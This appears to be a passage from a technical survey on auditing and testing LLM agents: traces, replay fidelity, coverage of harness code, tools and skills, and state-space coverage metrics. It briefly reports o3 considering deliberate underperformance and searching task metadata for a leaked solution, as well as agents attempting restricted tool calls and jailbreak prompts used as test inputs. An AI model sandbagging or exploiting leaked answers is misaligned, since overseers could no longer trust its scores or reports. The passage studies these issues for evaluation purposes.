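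The references in an agent's output are therefore weak evidence of what the agent depends on. An agent may name the database description only because its instructions mention it, or may depend on it without naming it. On a second workload, in which a single agent worked on changing targets, Khan had GPT-4o identify the shards in use from the agent's text. GPT-4o was right about 92% of the shards it named but found only 59% of those in use. On that workload, only 7.4% of references lacked a logged read in the same step. The 73.9% figure therefore applies to one arrangement of agents and one narrow window, and we can infer little from it about agents in general.

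The shop's refund agent may search its memory once, when a customer first writes, and decide about the photo ten messages later. An auditor who looks only at the span for that decision will miss the search, which is recorded at the start of the conversation, and may conclude that memory played no part. If the harness loads the notes into the prompt without reporting a memory operation, the trace may contain no search at all.

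### Rebuilding a run from its trace

If a trace were complete, someone could rebuild the run from it and get the same result. Liu and Lu (2026) tried this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o. AppWorld agents act by writing code, so a replay executes the archived code in a fresh copy of the simulated apps without calling the model. Any difference between the original and the replay must therefore come from the software around the model.

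A computer's random number generator produces a fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. The generator's state includes its current position in that sequence. Liu and Lu replayed each run four times, for 284 attempts in total. Two attempts used the declared settings, which included the seed, and the other two also reset the generator to the seed before every recorded step. They counted a run as reproduced under a setup only if both attempts with that setup matched the archive.

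| What had to match the archive | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict alone | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The verdict here includes the number of tests passed and failed. One run hit a resource limit under both settings, so its final state is unknown.

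Logins account for most of the gap between 42 and 68 matching runs. When an agent logs in to an app, the app issues a credential with a randomly drawn expiry time, and the agent's code often prints it. The printed text matches the archive only if the random number generator is at the same position as in the archived run. Under the declared settings, all 41 runs with at most one login matched, but only one of the 30 runs with more logins did. Resetting the generator raised that to 27 of 30.

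Liu and Lu stopped 25 of these replays at the first differing expiry time, then ran the rest of the archived code separately. In 24 of them, the final database changes and the verdict matched the archive, so the difference affected only the text. The other was the run that hit the resource limit. Counting every difference in printed text as a failed replay would therefore badly overstate the problem. Ignoring such differences is safe for fixed code but perhaps not for a live agent, which might react to the changed text.

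Four other runs printed the right text and got the right verdict, but ended with different databases under the declared settings. Liu and Lu compared the actual rows to check that the recorded changes didn't merely differ in order. They found differences in the phone app's tables of users and text messages, and in stored password-reset codes. Each setting reproduced its own rows when repeated, and only the replays with the reset matched the archived changes. The scoring program was not necessarily at fault, because it tests what the task requires and not every field in the database. All four runs had failed originally and failed again, so a log of verdicts would not show the difference. The four runs come from only two families of tasks.

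State can differ even when the databases match. Another run, with 65 recorded steps and 20 logins, was the only one with repeated logins to pass the strictest comparison under both settings. Its printed output, verdict and database rows all matched, but the position of the random-number generator, which none of the comparisons included, did not.

Every available comparison had found the two replays identical. Liu and Lu then made the same extra request in both, asking the simulated music app to send a password reset code to a fixed address. Both replays returned the same response, but the app had generated different codes, so the rows in the music and email databases now differed. The difference disappeared when the researchers set the code generator to a common value just before the request. An unrecorded variable, the generator's value, had changed a later result. Either code would work,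 so this did not affect whether any task succeeded.

A second experiment on the same run showed a more tangible effect. With the reset, the run's 20 logins all produced the same credential, while under the declared settings they produced 20 different ones. The archived code printed only the first. Liu and Lu added a short program that logged out with the latest credential and then tried to add a playlist with the first one. The app refused when the credentials were all the same, because logging out had cancelled the first one too, but it added the playlist when they differed. The app keeps its list of cancelled credentials outside the database, so the outcome could not have been predicted from the recorded database changes.

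The timing of a recording also matters. In ten cases, exports of the database no longer matched after the scoring program ran. Scoring had changed which database the export used as its reference, though the original rows were unchanged. Exporting from the original connections fixed all ten cases.

All of this concerns the state of the environment and its software, not the agent's memory or prompt. The study covers one old version of one benchmark, and a smaller check of 12 runs on BFCL, another tool-use benchmark, found no differences. Still, if a replay of fixed code ends differently from the original run, the trace omits something, while a matching replay shows only that nothing omitted has affected the results so far.

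### Reasoning the operator cannot fully read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace that includes this text can reveal intentions that don't show in the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 considered deliberately underperforming and then answered honestly. In another, o3 looked for a leaked solution in the task's metadata but didn't find it. Neither episode would have changed a score. For an agent with persistent state, the reasoning may also show what led to a decision. If the refund agent writes that it is skipping the photo because of a note about this customer, the staff know which record to correct.

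The absence of a note from the reasoning is much weaker evidence, because an agent can follow a note without mentioning it. The false claims in Khan's study are also a reason not to trust a model's account of which information it used. A full text log of the experiments by Dabas and colleagues would contain the memories that changed the tools' settings, but a reader would have no particular reason to connect those memories to the settings.

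The operator may also not have the model's full reasoning. Wang notes that the OpenTelemetry conventions can represent an agent's planning step but do not expose a model's private reasoning. A provider can return a summary of the reasoning instead, or an encrypted block that the operator's software passes back with the next call so that the model can continue from it. The agent's next action then depends partly on text that the operator stores but cannot read. A provider that compacts the conversation on its own servers can create the same problem. Chen's summaries were ordinary text, so Chen could read them and establish that they dropped rules. An operator can't check an encrypted summary for missing rules.

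Saving an encrypted block has some value because, as long as the provider accepts it, the shop can start several tests from the same saved conversation and ask the agent for something the rule forbids. If the agent refuses from Monday's block and complies from Tuesday's, the staff know that the block affects its response, provided they kept everything else the same and repeated the test enough times. They still have to infer what changed in the block from the agent's behaviour.

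## How thoroughly do tests exercise an agent's code, tools and skills?

Most of an agent is easier to inspect than an encrypted block, which its operator can't read. The harness is ordinary code, the tools are on a list, and the skills are written instructions. A developer can count the lines, tools and instructions that the tests reach, and see which parts could change without any test running them.

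### Counting what tests reach

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of the possible paths at each decision that they take. Suppose the refund agent's harness checks whether a refund exceeds 100 dollars, asks for a person's approval if it does, and then pays. A test with a 150-dollar refund runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But it never skips the approval step, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a 60-dollar refund brings branch coverage to 100%.

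The same fraction works for anything a developer can list:

$$C=\frac{\text{items that at least one test reaches}}{\text{all items on the list}}$$

A test suite that leads the refund agent to look up orders, pay refunds and write to customers, but never to pass a case to a person, covers three of the four tools, or 75%. Bhardwaj calculates the same fraction for models by dividing the number tested by the number the developer intends to support. But there is no agreed list of what an agent's tests should cover. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that developers have no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient, and that line and branch coverage miss things such as memory and the agent's choice of tools.

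### Harness code that depends on the model

Xiong and colleagues measured how much code the developers' own tests cover in ten popular open-source agents. They focused on harness code that depends on the model's output. Their analysis program finds this code by marking every call to a model and following the output through the code. It counts any statement that uses part of the output or runs only if the output meets some condition. It then follows the results of those statements in the same way until it finds no new ones. In the refund agent, the program would count the code that reads the amount from the model's tool call, but not the code that loads the payment system's address at startup.

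On average, this code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches, probably because the harness has to decide what to do with each answer from the model.

| Agent | Use | Tests | Lines covered | Branches covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 595 | 92.83% | 83.09% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 549 | 68.14% | 62.18% |
| OpenClaw | General | 2,352 | 56.73% | 50.55% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 2,646 | 54.91% | 53.42% |
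| Aider | Coding | 489 | 53.87% | 48.93% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 90 | 44.81% | 44.15% |
| Browser Use | Operating websites | 869 | 28.30% | 25.48% |
| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 478 | 27.09% | 25.76% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 47 | 10.67% | 11.49% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 75 | 5.39% | 6.73% |
| Average | | | 44.27% | 41.18% |

The two coverage columns refer only to the model-dependent code. In eight of the ten agents, the tests reached a smaller share of these lines than of all the project's lines. The number of tests is a poor guide to coverage, since OpenHands has over four times as many as Kimi Code but covers far less. The tests caught only about a third of the faults that the researchers planted in the model-dependent code.

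The percentages are based only on the automated tests in each repository. Running the agent on a benchmark as well may exercise more of its code, but the score would reflect only faults that affect the benchmark's tasks.

### Why accumulated state is hard to test

Xiong and colleagues also randomly sampled 700 conditions from the model-dependent code and examined what each one checks and how. The tests produced every outcome for 25.57% of the conditions and only some outcomes for 24.57%. They never reached the other 49.86%.

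The tests produced every outcome for only 21.71% of the conditions that read agent context state, which is information that builds up during a run from the model's earlier outputs. The share was 43.42% for conditions that read the contents of tool calls and 17.71% for those that read text written by the model. It was 50% for policy guards, the conditions that decide whether a rule allows an action, but the sample had only 30 of them. Policy guards are also a less fair comparison for context state than tool calls are, because they come from a separate classification and some conditions may be in both groups.

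A policy guard is easy to test because the test can replace the policy with a function that returns yes, and then with one that returns no. Testing a branch that depends on context state takes more preparation. Suppose the refund agent's harness has a branch that runs when it has just compacted the history while a refund was waiting for approval. A test of that branch needs a long conversation, a summary, an unfinished tool call, and an approval request that refers to the same call. If one of these doesn't match the others, the program may stop before it reaches the branch, or reach it in a state that could never occur in real use.

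All ten projects use mocks, which return a prepared answer in place of the model. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocks because they make tests repeatable. But a mocked answer is only part of the situation the refund test needs. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable tools that also replay whole sequences of model responses and imitate the servers and environment the agent works with. OpenClaw's mocks are less systematic, so its developers must rebuild much of the situation for each new path.

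An experiment with automatically written tests supports the idea that these tools explain the difference in coverage, though a comparison of two projects cannot prove it. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, in which GPT-5-mini writes tests for code that existing tests don't reach. The model gets guidance on meeting the requirements that parts of the harness place on each other, and it can look up the relevant definitions. In two hours per project, HarnessTester raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.84 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.41. Without the guidance and the lookups, the gains were about half as large.

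The researchers then ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from each codebase and found 122 bugs. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69. Eleven of the unconfirmed bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports.

Higher coverage still leaves many faults undetected. In another experiment, HarnessTester received the locations of the functions containing 250 old bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. It detected 43 of the bugs (17%), compared with two for the best existing test generator.

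One of the new bugs involved an unusual value, a list inside another list. Browser Use saves a history of its actions and masks credentials before it writes the file. The masking code worked for a credential in a simple list but missed one in a nested list. A test with a simple list would have run the same code and passed.

Developers of other projects also seem to focus more on permissions than on accumulated state. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that developers mostly validate basic functions and restrict high-risk actions.

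### Tools and delegation between agents

Some systems divide work among several specialised agents, each with its own tools. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents such a system as a graph of agents and tools, whose connections show which tools each agent may use, which it may not use, and which other agents it can delegate to. In a small airline example, one agent routes requests, one answers questions and one changes seats. Each of the two tools is permitted for one agent and restricted for the other two. The tests therefore have 13 items to cover: three agents, two permitted agent-tool pairs, four restricted pairs and four delegations.

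To cover an item, GPT-4.1-mini writes a customer message that should lead the agents to use that tool or delegation. The software runs the agents, which also use GPT-4.1-mini, and checks the trace. If the expected event doesn't occur, the model sees what happened and tries again, up to five attempts in all. The tools are dummies that only record calls. Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied this to ten workflows with 403 items:

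| Kind of item | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 49 | Not reported separately |
| Permitted pairs of agent and tool | 65 | The agent used the tool in 45 |
| Restricted pairs of agent and tool | 248 | The agent tried to use the tool in 23 |
| Delegations | 41 | The handover occurred in 31 |

The numbers here are from the detailed results, which add up correctly. The abstract has different totals (54 of 75 permitted pairs and 36 of 48 delegations).

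Most of the 20 missed permitted pairs are less worrying than they look. One investment workflow accounts for 11 of them, and many of its supposed tools were handovers that the test software could not call as tools. Elsewhere, the agents mostly missed tools that were several handovers away or that overlapped with another agent's speciality.

The result for restricted pairs is harder to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh rightly do not count a restriction as tested just because the agent never called the tool. But their experiment counts it as tested only if the agent attempts a violation, so an agent that always obeyed would score zero. For the other 225 pairs, we know only that a few messages did not lead the agent to attempt a violation.

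The 23 attempts may also overstate the danger. In all ten workflows, the permitted and restricted pairs together include every possible combination of agent and tool, so a restricted tool seems to be any tool the developer did not give to that agent. To record an attempt, the test software has to offer the agent a dummy version of the tool, which the agent probably would not have had in the original program.

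Repeated attempts can also hide a fault. In one workflow, an assistant should hand over to a Spanish-speaking agent when the user prefers Spanish. The first three test messages asked for help in Spanish, and one added that the user was more comfortable in Spanish, but the assistant answered them all itself. The fourth mentioned being connected to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant made the handover. The delegation counts as covered because it worked once. A developer might care more about the earlier messages, at least one of which should arguably have triggered the handover.

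The study ran each test procedure once per workflow, and most of the workflows are demonstrations or research projects, so the percentages roughly indicate what the method finds. A second run could produce somewhat different percentages.

### Instructions in a skill

The parts of a skill are harder to list because a skill is ordinary prose. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) turn this prose into separate rules, each with a situation and a required behaviour. For example, one rule requires the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. The agent passes if it uses formulas and fails if it calculates the values in Python and pastes in the results. Either way, the rule counts as covered, because the situation arose and the agent's behaviour could be judged. If the agent never adds calculated values, the rule is not covered.

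The researchers applied the method to SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks that come with skills. A language model proposed rules from 202 skills and people corrected them, producing 4,283 rules. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the rules with the visible record of each run to decide which rules were covered. On a sample of 359 cases, the judge agreed with human labels 88.58% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98.05% of the time.

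| Model | Harness | Rules covered | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 45.51% | 40.23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 43.73% | 32.95% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 43.60% | 53.26% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 41.64% | 37.55% |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 38.66% | 52.87% |

In a typical run, more than half of the rules in the skills had no test. Editing one of those rules would probably not change the task's result. The percentages are averages per run, so the share of rules that at least one run covered is probably higher.

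All five configurations worked on the same tasks with the same skills, yet their coverage differed by up to seven percentage points. Judge error may explain some of the difference, but agents also take different routes through a task and so encounter different rules. A new model version could therefore change what a test suite covers even if nobody edits the suite or the skills.

Tan and colleagues also report that rule coverage was about ten points higher in successful runs than in failed ones. This comparison needs care because, for Claude Code, both groups have higher coverage than the average for all its runs, which is impossible if all three figures use the same rules and runs.

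*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) measures how well tests cover the requirements in a prompt, using a model's attention to link the requirements to tests. The measure is meant for testing code that a model generates from the prompt. It would not show the shop which refund rules in its agent's prompt file the evaluation suite exercises.

### Using coverage to revise skills

A fail label may help a developer repair a skill, because it identifies an applicable rule that the agent did not follow. Tan and colleagues rewrote skills to emphasise the rules that agents had broken in failed tasks, without adding new information, and ran each task three more times. On average, 16.0% of these attempts succeeded, from 7.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 30.7% for GPT-5.5. They did not rerun the tasks with the original skills, so some of these successes may be due to chance.

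In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed, without changing the skills. On average, seven (13%) succeeded, which gives a rough idea of how often a retry succeeds by luck. The comparison is loose because those were different skills, written by the model itself. It still suggests that much of the 16.0% average could come from repetition, though probably not all of GPT-5.5's 30.7%.

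The same study uses the labels in a longer repair process called SkillPlumber. When an agent fails a task, a judge model labels each instruction in the skill without knowing the result. A second agent then investigates the cause:

- If the agent ignored an instruction, would following it have helped, and what would make it easier to follow?
- If the agent followed an instruction, was the instruction wrong?
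- If the situation never arose, does the instruction matter for this task?

The second agent revises the skill and the first tries the task again, up to five times or until it succeeds. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, three models each solved 71 to 90 with their initial skills and 134 to 146 with SkillPlumber. With the strongest competing method for each model, they solved 105 to 128.

Extra attempts account for some of this improvement. GPT-5.5 solved 35 of 87 SkillsBench tasks with its initial skills. When the researchers ran those unchanged skills five more times, GPT-5.5 solved 48 tasks at least once, compared with 59 for SkillPlumber.

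To isolate the effect of the coverage labels, the researchers removed them and gave the second agent only the traces and test results. It repaired 19 of the 52 failed tasks, compared with 24 when it had the labels. Seven tasks succeeded only with the labels and two only without them, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time if the labels had no effect. Three further runs of the final skills provide somewhat stronger evidence. The skills revised with labels solved an average of 22 tasks and the others 17, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.3 to 9.7 tasks.

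The labels had a clearer effect on which instructions the agent edited. In the first revision, the agent changed 51.9% of the lines it had not followed when it had labels, compared with 25.0% when it had none. It changed between 22% and 23% of the lines it had followed, with or without labels.

SkillPlumber revises and scores each skill on the same task, so its results do not show whether the revised skill works on other tasks. If the shop used it on a claim for a broken lamp, the agent might improve the rules for photos and remove a rule about perishable goods, which the claim does not involve. The researchers told the agent not to remove a rule merely because the situation it covers had not come up, but if the agent removed the rule anyway, the lamp test would still pass.

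A skill that works with one model may also work less well with another. Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks with skills revised for GPT-5.5, and 26 with skills revised for Opus. Test results for a skill therefore only partly apply after the provider replaces the model.

### The state behind a covered component

These coverage measures count the components that tests reach, regardless of what the agent's state contained at the time. Suppose the refund agent's harness has a function that searches memory and adds any notes it finds to the prompt. Two tests, one with an empty store and one with a single invented note, may run every line and branch of that function. Its coverage is then 100% in March and still 100% in April, after the agent has added 400 notes, including the one that exempts a customer from sending photos. The tests exercised memory minimally, but neither used a store that resembled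 the one in deployment.

Workflow coverage would also stay the same if a supplier changed a real tool, because the tests use dummy tools. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made a dummy tool return garbled data, the agent sometimes produced a plausible answer from it. The test still passed because it required only that the agent call the tool, keep running, give some reply and not show the customer the internal error.

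Skill coverage depends more on behaviour, because its pass and fail labels record whether the agent followed each rule. But the refund agent may follow the photo rule when its memory is empty and break it after reading the exemption. Both runs cover the rule, so a count of covered rules does not distinguish them.

The shop could test each rule under several states, for example with an empty memory, with notes about the customer, and just after compaction. If each of the agent's eight state variables had only two possible values, there would be $2^8=256$ combinations for every rule. A memory store can hold any number of notes, so the shop would first have to decide which memory contents to treat as equivalent.

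## How can coverage of a state space be expressed as a number?

Grouping memory contents into equivalent classes also gives a coverage score, which is a share, a usable denominator. Without grouping, the denominator would be the number of states an agent could be in, which has no limit. Even if only 100 different notes existed, each either in the memory store or not, there would be $2^{100}$ possible stores, or about $10^{30}$, and no test suite could reach a measurable share of them.

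Researchers replace this denominator by counting the updates a program makes, counting classes of states, weighting those classes by how often they occur in deployment, or measuring activity inside the model. The resulting percentages mean different things, so you can't infer coverage on one scale from an 80% on another.

### Counting the updates that a test checks

A program can store an unlimited number of values, but only a limited number of its lines store them. In 2007, Ken Koster and David Kao proposed state coverage, which is the share of a program's state updates that at least one assertion depends on. An assertion is a line in a test that compares a value with what the tester expects. David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed a related measure, checked coverage, in 2011. Calculating it means tracing backwards from each assertion to find the statements that contributed to the value,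 then dividing their number by the number of statements that tests could run.

Five lines are enough to show the difference:

```
1  amount = order.price
2  order.refunded = amount
3  memory.add(note)
4  customer.contacts = customer.contacts + 1
5  assert order.refunded == 60
```

The first four lines belong to the refund agent's harness, and the fifth is the test. The test runs all four harness lines, so line coverage is 100%. Lines 2, 3 and 4 each change something that outlasts the function, but the assertion depends only on the change in line 2, so state coverage is one in three, or 33%. Line 1 also contributes to the sum that the assertion compares, so checked coverage is two lines in four, or 50%. The test would still pass if line 3 stored the wrong note. Line coverage counts line 3 as covered anyway, but the other two measures don't.

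The backwards search works well in ordinary code but becomes unreliable when it reaches the model. Suppose the harness loads a note into the prompt and the model then outputs a refund of 60 dollars. A tracing program would treat the refund as depending on everything in the prompt, so an assertion about the amount would mark the line that loaded the note as checked, even though the agent might have paid 60 dollars whatever the note contained. Both measures also ignore the values that pass through the code, as line coverage does.

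### Counting distinct states

A developer can count states directly after grouping them with a state abstraction, a rule that sorts the unlimited possible states into a finite number of classes. One class might hold every memory store with no note about the current customer.

In AgentAssay, the testing software that Bhardwaj describes, an agent's state consists of its position in the workflow, its variables (such as tool outputs and counters), and a hash of the recent conversation, which is a short code computed from the text. An abstraction sorts these states into classes, and the score is

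$$C_{\text{state}}=1-e^{-N/\lambda}$$

Here $N$ is the number of different classes that the tests reached, and $\lambda$ is a constant that should equal the number of classes expected for that type of agent. The score starts at 0 and rises by a smaller amount with each new class, never reaching 1.

If the tests reach 50 classes and the developer has set $\lambda$ to 50, the score is 0.63. The same tests score 0.86 with $\lambda$ at 25 and 0.10 with $\lambda$ at 500. The scale is odd even when $\lambda$ is right, because a suite that reaches all 50 of an agent's classes still scores only 0.63.

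Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing $\lambda$ is circular, since a developer has to test the agent to estimate the constant that the test score depends on. The choice can also determine whether a release needs human review. AgentAssay takes the geometric mean of state coverage and four other coverage scores, and it approves a release automatically only if the tests pass and the mean reaches a minimum. If the tests pass and the other four scores and the minimum are all 0.80, then $\lambda=50$ gives a mean of 0.76 and a person has to review the release, while $\lambda=25$ gives a mean of 0.81 and AgentAssay approves it.

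The abstraction matters at least as much. Two conversations that differ by one character have different hashes, so an abstraction that kept the hash would put almost every test in its own class. A shop that ran 200 different conversations with $\lambda=50$ would then score 0.98, even if all 200 were about delivery times.

A higher score would still be useful if it predicted that a suite finds more faults. Bhardwaj states this relationship as a proposition, under some conditions on how faults are distributed, and cites the paper's experiments as support. But those 5,250 trials produced figures for tokens, cost and response time, and no coverage scores to compare with faults. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation.

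For the routes an agent takes through a task, AgentAssay estimates the total from the data instead. It uses the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area from a sample of animals. If a sample contains $d$ different classes, of which $f_1$ appear exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

$$\hat S=d+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If many classes appear only once, there are probably many more to find. The shop could apply the same formula to states. Suppose 1,000 of its live conversations fall into 50 classes, 20 of which appear once and five twice. The estimated total is $50+400/10=90$, so the shop has seen about 56% of the classes. If the next conversation belongs to a new class, the estimate rises to about 95 and the share seen falls to 54%, even though the shop has seen one more class. Bhardwaj notes that the score for routes can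 drop in this way. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. If only two classes had appeared twice, rather than five, the estimated total would have been 150.

### Weighting states by deployment

A count of classes gives a state that occurs in every second conversation the same weight as one that occurs once a year. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, propose weighting each state by its share of deployment. Their state blind-spot mass is the total share of deployment that falls in states with too few examples:

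$$B(\tau)=\sum_s d(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{N(s)<\tau\}$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of deployment spent in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of recorded examples of that state, and $\tau$ is the smallest number of examples that the evaluator considers sufficient. The bracketed term is 1 if the state has fewer than $\tau$ examples and 0 otherwise. An agent also has to choose what to do in a state, so they define the same quantity for pairs of a state and an action:

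$$B^{SA}(\tau)=\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{N(s,a)<\tau\}$$

The shop could take the shares from its live conversations and the counts from its evaluation suite. It might group states by what the agent's memory holds about the current customer:

| Contents of memory | Share of live conversations | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| No notes about the customer | 70% | 185 |
| Notes, but no exemption from photos | 27% | 15 |
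| Notes that include an exemption | 3% | 0 |

By a plain count, the tests cover two of the three classes, or 67%. The untested class makes up only 3% of deployment. But if the shop requires at least 20 tests for each class, the 15 tests with ordinary notes are too few, and the blind-spot mass rises to 30%.

Pal and Bhattacharya computed these quantities on a public log of purchasing at a multinational company. The log covers purchases from order to payment, with 251,734 cases, 1,595,923 events and 42 kinds of action. They took both the shares and the counts from this log. Their coarsest abstraction defines the state by the current activity alone, such as recording an invoice. The next adds the type of item and whether the company checks invoices against received goods. The finest also adds the value of the transaction, in five bands, and whether a person or a system acted.

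| What defines the state | States | Pairs of state and action | Share in states seen under 1,000 times | Share in pairs seen under 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 42 | 498 | 0.21% | 3.24% |
| Activity, item type, invoice check | 190 | 1,217 | 2.12% | 6.81% |
| All of these, value and actor | 668 | 3,262 | 4.60% | 12.53% |

The log has about 1.34 million decisions about what to do next, so 12.53% is about 168,000 decisions. An evaluator who looked only at states, with the coarsest abstraction, would have put the gap at 0.21%. Both figures come from the same log, so the difference is due entirely to the way of counting.

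A threshold of 1,000 examples is strict, and lowering it quickly reduces the percentages. With the finest abstraction, 4.62% of decisions fall in pairs with fewer than 200 examples, and 1.65% in pairs with fewer than 50. A sensible threshold depends on how precisely the evaluator needs to know the error rate. If an agent errs in 5% of cases, 1,000 independent tests measure that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, and 50 tests to within about six.

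Pal and Bhattacharya also report a risk-weighted version, in which pairs count for more if they involve large sums or exceptional steps, such as removing a block on a payment. At the threshold of 1,000 it is 5.05%. The weights lie between 0 and 1, so weighting can only reduce the number, and 5.05% should not be compared with the unweighted 12.53% or taken as a better result.

People and conventional software produced the log, with no AI agent involved, and Pal and Bhattacharya simulated an agent from it. They used the first 80% of cases to find the most common next action in each state, and checked how often that action matched what happened in the remaining 20%. The simulated agent passed a decision to a person if the state had fewer than 50 examples, if the usual next actions were too varied, or if the sums were large. At one middle setting, it was expected to be right in 67.5% of the decisions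 it took itself, based on the frequencies in the earlier cases, and it was right in 63.7%.

This is evidence that past frequencies predict how well an imitator of past behaviour will do, but it is weaker evidence about a language model, which might handle a rare state easily or get a common one wrong. The comparison also counts every departure from the log as an error, even where another action would have been acceptable. It does not test whether errors are more common in the blind spots, which an evaluator would most like to know.

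### What blind-spot mass implies for accuracy

Blind-spot mass has one advantage over the other scores, which is that it limits what a test result can prove. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of accuracy on the supported pairs and on the blind ones:

$$\text{accuracy}=(1-B)\,p_{\text{supported}}+B\,p_{\text{blind}}$$

Suppose tests show that an agent is right 98% of the time on the supported pairs, and $B$ is 12.53%. $p_{\text{blind}}$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so overall accuracy is at least $0.8747\times0.98=85.7\%$ and at most $0.8747\times0.98+0.1253=98.3\%$. This range is always $B$ wide, so more tests on the supported pairs cannot narrow it.

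The lower end is a worst case. An agent that is right 98% of the time in common situations is unlikely to be wrong every time in a situation that came up 900 times. Lowering the threshold to 50 narrows the range to between 96.4% and 98.0%, but the supported part then includes pairs with as few as 50 examples, so the 98% may be less certain.

The range applies to single decisions, but customers care about whole cases. Pal and Bhattacharya applied their rules for involving a person to the decisions in the full log. With one setting of the rules, 72.2% of decisions would not have needed a person, but only 49.6% of cases consisted entirely of such decisions. With a stricter setting, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. A gap in coverage can likewise affect a larger share of cases than of decisions, since one poorly supported decision is enough to affect a case.

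### Estimating the share of states nobody has seen

A log cannot show how much of deployment falls in states missing from it. If $\tau=1$ and the example counts and shares both come from the same log, the formula for blind-spot mass always gives zero, because a state with no examples in the log also has a measured share of zero.

A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, gives an estimate. If $f_1$ states appear exactly once among $n$ observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new state is roughly

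$$\hat P(\text{new})=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If we remove one observation from the log at random, the probability that its state appears nowhere else in the log is $f_1/n$, because $f_1$ of the $n$ observations are of states that appear exactly once. The next observation will be in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the probability that its state is new is about $f_1/n$.

In the shop's sample of 1,000 conversations, 20 classes appeared exactly once, so about 2% of future conversations should fall in classes missing from the sample. The Chao1 estimate for the same sample implied that 40 of 90 classes were missing. Both estimates can be right because the missing classes are rare. The shop can use the 2% to estimate how many customers are at risk, and the 40 to work out how many classes it still has to find if it wants a test for every kind of situation.

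The Good-Turing estimate is also a special case of blind-spot mass, $B(\tau)$, with the threshold $\tau$ set to 2. The only states in the log below this threshold are those with one example. Each has a share of $1/n$, so their total share is $f_1/n$, which is the Good-Turing estimate.

The estimate assumes that future conversations come from the same mix as past ones, so it would not have helped the shop anticipate states that appear only after the provider replaces the model or a supplier changes a tool. Pal and Bhattacharya make a similar point mathematically by splitting deployment into a part the log could in principle represent and a part it never could. Their own log, for example, records what employees did, so it cannot contain situations that only an AI agent would create.

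### Measuring activations

Another group of measures uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, instead of grouping memories and tools. This approach is older than AI agents. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, traces it back to 2017. The simplest version, neuron coverage, is based on line coverage. It counts a neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, as covered if at least one test input pushes its activation above a threshold. Later versions divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections reached, or count which neurons are among the most active.

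Researchers hoped that tests which exercise more of a network would find more of its errors. Guo and colleagues still list the connection between this kind of coverage and the purposes of testing as an open problem.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to solve two difficulties that large language models add. First, some of the measures require the normal range of every neuron, and finding it means running the model on its whole training set. Second, even when a measure is practical, most neurons respond to things unrelated to the test's purpose. In the paper's experiments, a plain suite of harmful prompts already activated at least 99% of the neurons on average, so simple neuron coverage could barely distinguish a good suite from a bad one.

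RACC measures coverage of a small number of directions in the activations. The researchers first run the model on 100 harmful prompts, the calibration set, and record the activations in its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these activations vary most. For a new prompt, the software calculates how far the activations extend along each direction. The simplest of RACC's six scores is the share of directions that at least one test prompt activates strongly:

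$$\text{SFC}=\frac{\text{directions that some test activates above the threshold}}{\text{all directions}}$$

Two of the other measures are the number of intensity levels that the tests reach and the number of directions that are dominant for at least one prompt. The remaining three concern combinations, such as the share of pairs of directions that a single prompt activates together.

To see whether the scores reward the right things, Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompt to a suite and measured the change. They used two collections of harmful prompts and three models with about seven billion parameters each. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it was supposed to refuse. The figures are average percentage changes from the original suite:

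| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

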